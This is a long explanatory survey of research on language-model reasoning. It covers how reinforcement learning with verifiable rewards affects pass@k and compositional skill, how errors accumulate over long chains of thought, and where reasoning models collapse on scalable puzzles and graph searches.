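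Some training on the new version can close much of the gap. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 78.2% of the word problems right after 40 updates on graphs followed by 40 on words, compared with 69.8% after 80 updates on words alone. The reverse order gave 43.1%, and starting with code instead of graphs did not help. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the word problems in African American Vernacular English, the best model's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 57.3%. A developer who trains a model on formal problems therefore cannot assume it will apply the same procedure when a user describes a problem in ordinary language.

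Broader gains do seem to carry over between subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. This need not conflict with the planning results. The model had not yet been trained to answer questions, so it could still learn general habits, such as working through a problem in order. Lin and colleagues started with models that already had such training and tested whether one particular procedure transferred.

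Another result from the same experiments suggests that the model already had much of the ability behind the improvement. Yin and colleagues also trained a version of the model on ordinary chat requests, scored by a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. This training used no reference answers, yet it raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% after RLVR on mathematics. Chat requests are unlikely to have taught the model much competition mathematics, though the scoring model may have favoured sound reasoning.

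### New reasoning, or the same reasoning more often?

When accuracy rises after RLVR, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Or it may now solve on the first attempt problems that it used to solve on one attempt in ten. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with a chance p of success on each independent attempt,

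pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In an invented test with two problems, A and B, training improves one result and worsens the other.

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

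Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR solved more problems on a single attempt than the base models they were trained from, but the base models overtook them with tens to hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

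They conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing reasoning more frequent but adds no new reasoning. The base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned a high probability to the text that the trained model wrote, though this was checked on only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which is fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

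A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for the hardest GSM8K word problems it had solved. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The programming results showed the same trend, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

How useful a high pass@256 is on a new problem depends on whether the user can check the answers. If a program can test every attempt, 255 failures may not matter. If the user can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, accuracy on a single attempt matters far more, and RLVR improves that. But the finding also means that a trained model can stop finding solutions it occasionally found before training, which is a disadvantage on unusual problems.

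### Replies from longer training and from composition

One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Sun and colleagues cite it for the claim that RL is most effective where the base model struggles, but they found no consistent pattern like this in their own, much smaller experiments. Yue and colleagues tried more attempts per problem, which helped slightly, and left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake the base models.

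The 2026 results on pass@k do not settle this question. Yin and colleagues found their trained models ahead at every number of attempts up to 32, on 90 AIME problems. But in the earlier study, the curves often crossed only after more than 32 attempts. Chen and colleagues found their model still ahead of the model it was trained from at 128 attempts, by 3.33 points on each of two AIME tests. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so each lead is a single problem.

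The other reply is that a new combination of old skills is a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue this using functions that transform strings of letters. A model that knows what f and g do separately has to work out f(g(x)), where g's output is f's input. They report that models can learn to do this through reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 basic functions, based the reward only on the final string, and also found large gains at different depths of nesting.

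Yuan and colleagues' task resembles the letter puzzles from the previous section, where models trained by imitation failed when two operations they had practised were paired for the first time. The models and training data also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the better results.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the result depends on the fine-tuning data. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite number system, where each calculation uses the previous answer. After fine-tuning on chains of two calculations, RLVR on chains of three to five produced large gains. When the fine-tuning included no chains, the same RLVR produced no gains, although the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The update rule may explain the difference. If a model almost never chains two calculations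 correctly, nearly every group of attempts fails and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that occasionally chains them correctly without fine-tuning on such examples would not need them.

Practice on combinations also helped in *Composition-RL* (2026), which joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on these pairs led to higher accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts, than RLVR on the original single problems.

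| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Likewise, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Developers who want a model to handle long chains of steps should therefore train it on some chains, even if they are short.

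The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with RLVR handled more numbers than they had in training, as well as some arrangements they had never practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and still struggled with expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). A single pass@k score would not show this difference.

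### What result would decide the dispute?

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a complete solution is about one in a million, so even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't before. So on long problems, a trained model could outperform its base model at any feasible number of attempts, even if Yue and colleagues are right about the individual steps.

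A decisive experiment would have to measure the steps too. Researchers would need a model whose training data they know and problems whose answers it cannot guess. They would measure how reliably the model carries out and connects the steps before and after RLVR, and use this to calculate how often it should solve the whole problem. If the trained model did no better than calculated, the training would only have made existing reasoning more reliable. If it did much better, and the base model produced nothing similar in many thousands of attempts, that would be strong evidence of new reasoning.

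An even clearer test would be whether a model starts using strategies that its base model doesn't. For example, a model might practise only on equations with rational roots and then start using the substitution that solves the fifth-degree equation above. Direct practice cannot reinforce a strategy that never appears in any attempt, so the strategy would have to emerge from practice on other problems. In the transformative tests of *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, this kind of transfer almost never happened.

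## Why do longer and deeper problems break learned reasoning?

A model can perform every step of a procedure correctly and still fail when a problem needs many steps. This can happen in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of failure and needs a different remedy.

### What written steps make possible

As explained in the first section, a language model does a fixed amount of computation before producing each token. This is because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below.

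Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and announces a long series of shuffles. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it one shuffle at a time. A faster way is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that ten rounds reduce 1,024 shuffles to a single shuffle. But even this method needs more rounds for a longer list, and a network can't add layers to match.

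*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises what theorists have proved about this limit. Without written steps, an idealised transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. The cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, whose circuits become deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can solve cup problems of every length in a single pass. A transformer of this kind can solve them if it is allowed to write a number of tokens proportional to the number of shuffles, for instance to record the ball's position after each one.

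Training may still fail to find a method that the network could carry out. For example, adding a list of numbers is a TC⁰ problem, so in principle a transformer could do it without written steps. Yet Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately. A similar gap can exist between what a model could do with written steps and what it has learned to do with them.

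### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
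| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete problems ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Likewise, if accuracy per step drops from 99.9% to 99% on unfamiliar material, the score on a short test will hardly change, but the model will fail on most problems of 100 steps.

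A constant error rate per step can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Suppose each level of a puzzle takes twice as many steps as the last. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step solves 88% of puzzles with 128 steps, 36% of those with 1,024 and under 2% of those with 4,096, which are only five levels above the first. So the abrupt drops in deployed models' accuracy, which the next section covers, don't by themselves show that a model has stopped reasoning.

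In the formula, any error is fatal, but reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%. The repairs raise its chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 90%, and the number of steps it can complete correctly half the time from 69 to 693.

However, a model that checks its work can also change correct steps into wrong ones. If it does this to one correct step in a thousand, the effective error rate doubles to about 0.2% and the length falls to about 350 steps. These mistakes matter more when the model is already accurate, because almost every step it checks is correct.

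### When one error leads to another

The formula also assumes that accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. In the main experiment, the models did the task without writing intermediate steps.

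Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be below 95.5% per turn to fail this often, which is inconsistent with its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

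The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

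Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because training rewards language models for likely continuations, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals. They also read records of failed runs by AI agents on three tests with more realistic tasks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures on each test resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because which step of a run went wrong is often a matter of opinion.

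Prompting ordinary models to write out steps did not remove the effect, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show it. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. This is encouraging, but the set-up made it easier to ignore old mistakes. The history left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to earlier answers when working on a new turn. A mistake in the middle of one long chain of thought stays in the text the model is continuing, and this experiment can't show whether it leads to more mistakes.

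When asked to check their earlier totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of room sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Assuming that a model will catch 90% of its own errors is therefore risky. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only because the task requires nothing except the latest total.

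Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose values they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, that is one uncorrected error in about 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. These models are from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. The task also had a fully specified procedure, with only a lookup and an addition at each step. The error rate per step is probably much higher in a difficult proof.

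### When training on short problems is enough

Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can, under some conditions, learn from very short problems to solve much longer ones. Each problem contains a starting value and a series of instructions, and the model has to write the value after each instruction. In one version, the value is like the position of a dial, and each instruction turns the dial by some amount. In the other, the value is like the position of a ball hidden under one of several cups, and each instruction shuffles the cups.

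Each instruction is labeled with its input and output. For example, one might define x₃ as x₂ turned by two places. To find x₃, the model needs the current value, x₂, and the one instruction that takes x₂ as its input. Applying that instruction is no harder in a long problem than in a short one.

Finding the right instruction does get harder. A transformer selects information through attention, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight. The weights always add up to 1, so every irrelevant instruction takes a little weight away from the relevant text. If each irrelevant piece has a weight r relative to all the relevant text together, and there are L such pieces, the share of attention that goes to the wrong places is

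rL / (1 + rL)

With r = 0.0001, the share is 1% for 100 irrelevant pieces and 50% for 10,000. With r = 0.01, it is already 50% for 100. How far a model can go beyond its training lengths therefore depends on how small training makes r. Training on short problems may not make r very small, because a model can solve them even with rather imprecise attention.

For the dial, training on problems of one and two steps is enough to make r very small. The trained model is almost perfect on all lengths up to the order of dᶜ, where d is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each label can occur only once in a problem, so the longest possible problem has a length of order d.

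For the cup-shuffling problem, the guarantee only covers problems up to twice the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute this limit to misleading instructions that happen to give the right result. Of the 120 ways to shuffle five cups, 24 move the ball from the second place to the fourth, so a model that uses the wrong shuffle may still get the right answer. Training can then finish before the model's attention has become precise.

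A small network trained on five-step problems was almost perfect at lengths of up to 160 steps on a dial with six positions. On five cups, it generalised only to a small multiple of the training length. This agrees with the theory, but the misleading instructions may not be the whole explanation, because they are almost as common in the dial task. One in five of the other instructions has the right effect by chance with the cups, and one in six with the dial. The cup task also has 120 instructions to learn, compared with six for the dial.

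Training in stages let the network solve longer cup problems. It solved problems of ten steps, trained on its own solutions, and repeated this with 20 and then 40 steps. Afterwards it did almost as well on cup problems of up to 160 steps as it did on the dial. This works because the problems at each stage are short enough that nearly all of the network's solutions are correct, so it rarely trains on its own errors.

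The proof requires strong assumptions. The network has a single layer, most of its attention weights are fixed at zero, and it learns to apply instructions before it learns to find them. It also has no positional encoding, the information most transformers receive about each token's position. Huang and colleagues think positional encoding may be one reason ordinary transformers fail on unfamiliar lengths. A model that finds information by its position has not been trained on positions beyond those in its longest training example. Their network instead finds an instruction by its label, and it still did so when they shuffled the instructions.

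The theorem is also about accuracy on each step when all earlier steps are correct, so it doesn't cover how errors accumulate. The experiments used a stricter test where the network wrote the whole chain itself and had to get every value right.

So a transformer doesn't necessarily fail just because a problem is long. But in a dial problem, it is always clear which earlier text the next step requires. In a mathematical proof, the next step may depend on a lemma from ten pages earlier, and the text may not indicate this.

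### Broad problems and deep problems

Because long chains bring these difficulties, writing steps could sometimes do more harm than good. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this in *Boule or Baguette?* with 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then". A model has to determine whether a statement is true. They fine-tuned one version of each model to write a proof before answering and another to answer immediately. They trained both versions on statements with proofs no longer than the median and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

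The boule and the baguette stand for two kinds of problem set. A set is broad if it contains many different statements of a given size, and deep if the proofs take many steps. The researchers used four sets:

- all kinds of statements, which is the broadest set
- statements that use only "if … then", also fairly broad
- searches through a list, such as whether p implies "q₁ or p or q₂", which is the narrowest set
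- variations on the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. This set is narrow and by far the deepest, because proofs can become exponentially long.

The table gives the accuracy on longer problems for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters on the pigeonhole set and 32 billion on the others.

| Problem set | Answer only | Proof first | Proof never reached an answer |
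|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| List search | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing proofs helped on the broad sets and hurt on the narrow ones. Tong and colleagues also took models that had learned to write proofs and trained them further to answer immediately. On the broad sets, these models did worse than models that continued to write proofs, so the advantage there doesn't come merely from having seen proofs in training.

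In list search, the model only has to check whether a name occurs twice, which takes no chain of dependent steps, so it isn't surprising that immediate answers were perfect. The pigeonhole result is more striking, because one would expect written steps to help most on those problems.

About half the pigeonhole proofs never reached an answer, and Tong and colleagues counted these as wrong. But even when the proof-writing model did answer, it was right on only 88% of true statements and 58% of false ones, compared with 100% and 81% for immediate answers. A separate check of 100 generated proofs used Lean, a program that verifies proofs. On average, the first 82% of the steps in a pigeonhole proof were valid, but the model did not produce a complete valid proof for any of the 15 statements it called true.

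The model's high score for immediate answers may depend on how narrow the pigeonhole set is. Tong and colleagues made all 51,000 statements in the set from just 36 underlying conditions by grouping the parts differently, so a model could learn to recognise many of these conditions without learning anything about how to prove such statements. The model did do more than always answer "false", although a program that did so would get a higher score because about 87% of the test statements are false. Averaged over true and false statements, the model's accuracy was 90.5%, while the program's would be 50%.

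The training proofs were also complete records of a search, including the dead ends. A model that imitates them has to write out every dead end, even if a shorter proof exists. Reinforcement learning might teach a model a shorter method, and Tong and colleagues say their results don't directly apply to models trained that way.

Attention also became diluted in a simpler experiment. A small transformer learned several separate chains of symbols and had to determine whether one symbol leads to another. One version answered directly, while the other first listed all the symbols in the second symbol's chain, so the first symbol appeared twice in the text if it belonged to that chain. The longer the chain, the less this repetition affected the network's output. Doubling the network's width doubled the chain length that the direct version could learn, but increased the length for the version with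 written steps by only about 40%. However, adding more chains made the direct version generalise worse and did not affect the version with written steps.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, put the benefit and cost of written steps into one formula. They treat a chain of thought as K sub-questions. A rule produces each sub-question from the original problem and the previous sub-questions and answers. For 7 × 26, the sub-questions could be 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model that has only practised such simple sums can solve 7 × 26 this way, even if it has never seen a problem of that form. The average error then has an upper limit with two parts:

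average error ≤ final-step error + carried error

The final-step error is how wrong the model would be on the last sub-question (140 + 42 in the example) if all its earlier answers were right. The carried error is how much its final answer changes because earlier mistakes gave it a different last sub-question, such as 150 + 42.

The final-step error depends on how closely the last sub-question resembles the training data, even if the original problem is completely unfamiliar. This is more hopeful than the bound from Zhao and colleagues in the first section, and it fits the evidence in the second section that familiarity with the steps seems to matter more than familiarity with the whole problem.

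The carried error depends on how sensitive each part of the process is to small changes:

carried error ≤ ½ · λ · φ · δ · α · D

D is the largest difference between the model's answer and the correct one on any possible question. The other factors measure sensitivity: φ is how much a change in a question can change the model's answer, δ is how much a change in earlier questions and answers can change the next question, and λ is how much a change in an answer can change its score. The remaining factor, α, describes how errors build up over K steps. In most cases it is

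α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

With 21 steps, α is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 20 if φδ is 1, and about 187 if φδ is 1.2. So errors can fade, add up or compound, depending on whether each step shrinks, preserves or magnifies them. But when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even if φδ is less than 1, because a mistake in one sub-question can pass directly to later ones and grow each time.

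Zhang and colleagues also prove that these limits on sensitivity are necessary. If a tiny change can make the model's answers, the rule or the scoring jump, the carried error can be as large as the scoring allows, even if the model's answers are almost exactly right on every question.

The bound is most useful for approximate quantities. If an estimate is 1% too high and the later steps only add and multiply a few such numbers, the result will usually be only slightly off. In logic or exact arithmetic, however, an answer is either right or wrong. If all wrong answers count as equally wrong, D reaches its maximum when the model gets even one possible question wrong, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The formula pⁿ, adjusted for corrections, is more informative for exact reasoning.

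The theory also assumes that the model has a correct way of breaking the problem down. It therefore applies to long multiplication, but not to problems where the main difficulty is finding the right approach, like those in *OMEGA* that required a new strategy.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in a model's results.

| Cause | Expected failure | Likely remedy |
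|---|---|---|
| Too little computation before each token | Immediate answers fail once a problem needs too many dependent steps | Write out the steps |
| Independent slips | Accuracy falls by the same factor with every added step | Make fewer slips or correct them reliably |
| Earlier errors lead to new ones | Steps get worse after the first mistake | Remove wrong steps from the text |
| Diluted attention | Steps get worse as the text grows, even if everything so far is correct | Remove irrelevant text or label what each step needs |
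| Chain too long to finish | The model gives no answer | Find a shorter method |
| Rule tied to one training length | The model fails on shorter problems as well as longer ones | Train on varied lengths |
| Unfamiliar step or strategy | The model fails even when the problem is short | Train on that step or strategy |

In the letter puzzles from the second section, the models failed even on strings shorter than those in training, which offer fewer chances for a mistake. A rule tied to one length can explain this failure, but accumulated errors and diluted attention can't.

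When a model fails only on long problems, researchers can replace its partial solution with a correct one and ask for the next step, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running totals. If the model now does as well as it did at the start, its earlier mistakes were the cause. If it still does worse, the cause is probably the length of the text, unless the later steps are inherently harder. The test requires knowing the correct steps, so researchers studying an unsolved problem can only run it on similar problems with known solutions.

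## Where do current reasoning models fail as problems grow?

Most of the experiments so far used small models or unusually narrow training. Researchers look for the limits of the reasoning models people actually use by making one kind of problem steadily larger and recording the size at which the models stop solving it. A study of this kind from Apple started a public dispute in June 2025 over whether reasoning models really reason and whether the test was fair. The second question has clearer answers, which make the later tests easier to interpret.

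### Four puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) uses four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of N different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

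They mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared each with a version that answers without long reasoning. The models tried every size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

| Puzzle | Task | Where accuracy collapsed | Fewest moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | About 8 disks | 255 |
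| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order | About 30 blocks | Not stated |

On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. The exact sizes varied between models.

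The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. Then they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Most surprisingly, when Shojaee and colleagues put a short recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They report the same for Checker Jumping, but that result is much weaker evidence. The algorithm they supplied for it tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the models still had to do the search themselves.

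The models also went wrong early in the eight-disk puzzle, typically making their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255. If they made mistakes at the same rate on smaller puzzles, they would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 60% of the time. Claude solved it almost every time. So the accumulation of independent mistakes described in the last section can't be the whole explanation. Either each move becomes less reliable as the puzzle grows, or the models have memorised the short solutions.

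### What the critics got right

A few days later, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that most of the failures came from the design of the experiments. Lawsen wrote the comment largely with an AI model. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) say in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that it began as a joke, but they consider some of its objections legitimate.

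One correct objection is that the original paper included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross when the boat holds three people, and a model that correctly said so would have got no credit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version. Their main finding for river crossing still holds, because accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross.

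The objection about output limits is only partly right. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but too few for 13. The revised paper leaves out anything above 12 disks. But as Lawsen concedes, most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. He attributes these earlier failures to models choosing to stop, and quotes one output that ends the list to avoid making it too long. That can explain an unfinished list of moves but not a wrong move near the start.

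Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token, and it still collapsed on every puzzle. Unlucky sampling is therefore not the main cause, but accumulated errors could be, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

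These results are consistent with each other. The models can give the method but can't reliably carry out hundreds of steps themselves. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. If a program can do a long calculation, it's better to ask the model for the program and run it.

### A replication with solvable puzzles

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*).

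For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. No single answer was long, yet Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that output length doesn't explain the failures. It is less informative about accumulated errors, because one mistake in any answer still made the whole run fail. Continuing from the middle may also be harder in one respect, since the model has to work out each time where it is in the procedure.

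Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most runs they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without making progress.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept to puzzles that have a solution. A boat for four allows a simple routine, however many pairs there are: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the routine never breaks the puzzle's rule. For 100 pairs it takes 197 crossings.

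A boat for three forces the solver to split up pairs, and with five pairs very few sequences of moves work. Gemini used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and had its lowest success rate with five pairs.

The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to which of two different puzzles will be harder for a model. Shojaee and colleagues accept this and say their measure of complexity is mainly for comparing different sizes of the same puzzle. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data included few of them.

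### Searches of adjustable depth

Short programs can solve all of these puzzles, so we can learn only a limited amount from the puzzles about problems that are harder to automate. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues designed a test that also has a version written in ordinary sentences.

The model gets a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. Suppose the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the model has to get from 5 to 6. It can start by going to 4 or to 3. It has to search two links ahead to find that 3 leads to 6 while 4 leads only to 1, so this problem has a lookahead of 2. The problem also has two branches, because two links leave the starting point.

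Lookahead is a better measure of the search than path length. If only one link leaves each point, the next step is obvious no matter how long the path is.

On NLGraph, an existing test of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 found 96% of the paths and o3-mini 99%. But the test's hard problems have so many links that their average lookahead is at most about 1.8. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800, ten for each combination of lookahead and number of branches.

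Accuracy fell abruptly to zero for every model. For the reasoning models, this happened at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when there were more branches. OpenAI's larger o3 model was too expensive to test fully, but at lookaheads of 300 and 512 it had 10% accuracy with two branches and 0% with more.

Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each response ended to see whether the models had hit the length limit. The reasoning models rarely had, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased, much as in the Apple study.

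They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 20 difficult problems where it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a link that was in the prompt. It then usually followed the wrong branch without further mistakes, so the later steps were consistent with one another but the conclusion was false.

Long paths without branches also caused failures, even though they require no search. But when the links were listed in path order, all the models were almost perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is the limit. The results also support a narrower explanation, that much of the difficulty is finding the right link in a long, shuffled list. This would be an example of the diluted attention discussed in the last section.

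### The same searches in words

The version in words turns each link into a sentence such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model has to name only the next step in a proof. Accuracy collapsed at smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32, even though the required answer is much shorter. The longer prompts may be part of the reason, but the result also agrees with Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that a procedure learned in one presentation often doesn't carry over to another.

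After the collapse, accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the scores expected from random guessing. Anyone testing a model with multiple-choice questions should therefore compare its score with chance, since 50% on two-option questions is no evidence of reasoning.

### How many real problems lie beyond the drop?

Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured lookahead in large collections of real data, including networks of facts, scientific citations and biomedical interactions. In two of the collections, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. So a search between two randomly chosen connected points will almost always be within the range the models could handle.

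Mathematical proofs look less favourable. In NaturalProofs, a collection of published proofs, the median proof was 16 lines long and a quarter had more than 32, which is about where accuracy collapsed on the next-step task.

This comparison is rough because lookahead measures the search needed to choose one step, while the number of lines measures the length of the finished proof. A 40-line proof may contain mostly routine steps. The figures for the networks are limited because they describe random pairs of points, which people don't ask about. The questions people most want help with may well be the ones that need a long search.

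Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested models on the real proofs. They changed one detail in a proof, such as the direction of an inequality, and asked the model whether the proof was correct and, if not, where the error was. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer proofs. The models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, which suggests that noise in the data accounts for part of the failure.

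Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models remain tightly bound to their training distribution. They give good evidence that performance drops sharply as problems grow, but only indirect evidence that the training distribution is the cause. They had no access to the training data, so they could not check whether the drop came where the training examples ran out.

### Newer models on nine puzzles

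Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (April 2026) extended the method to nine tasks in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They kept the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, measuring water with two jugs, graph colouring, sums with letters in place of digits, and Boolean satisfiability (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions). Each task had five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked the answers.

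The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both newer than the models in the 2025 studies. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini over 70%. The average pass rate across all models and tasks fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

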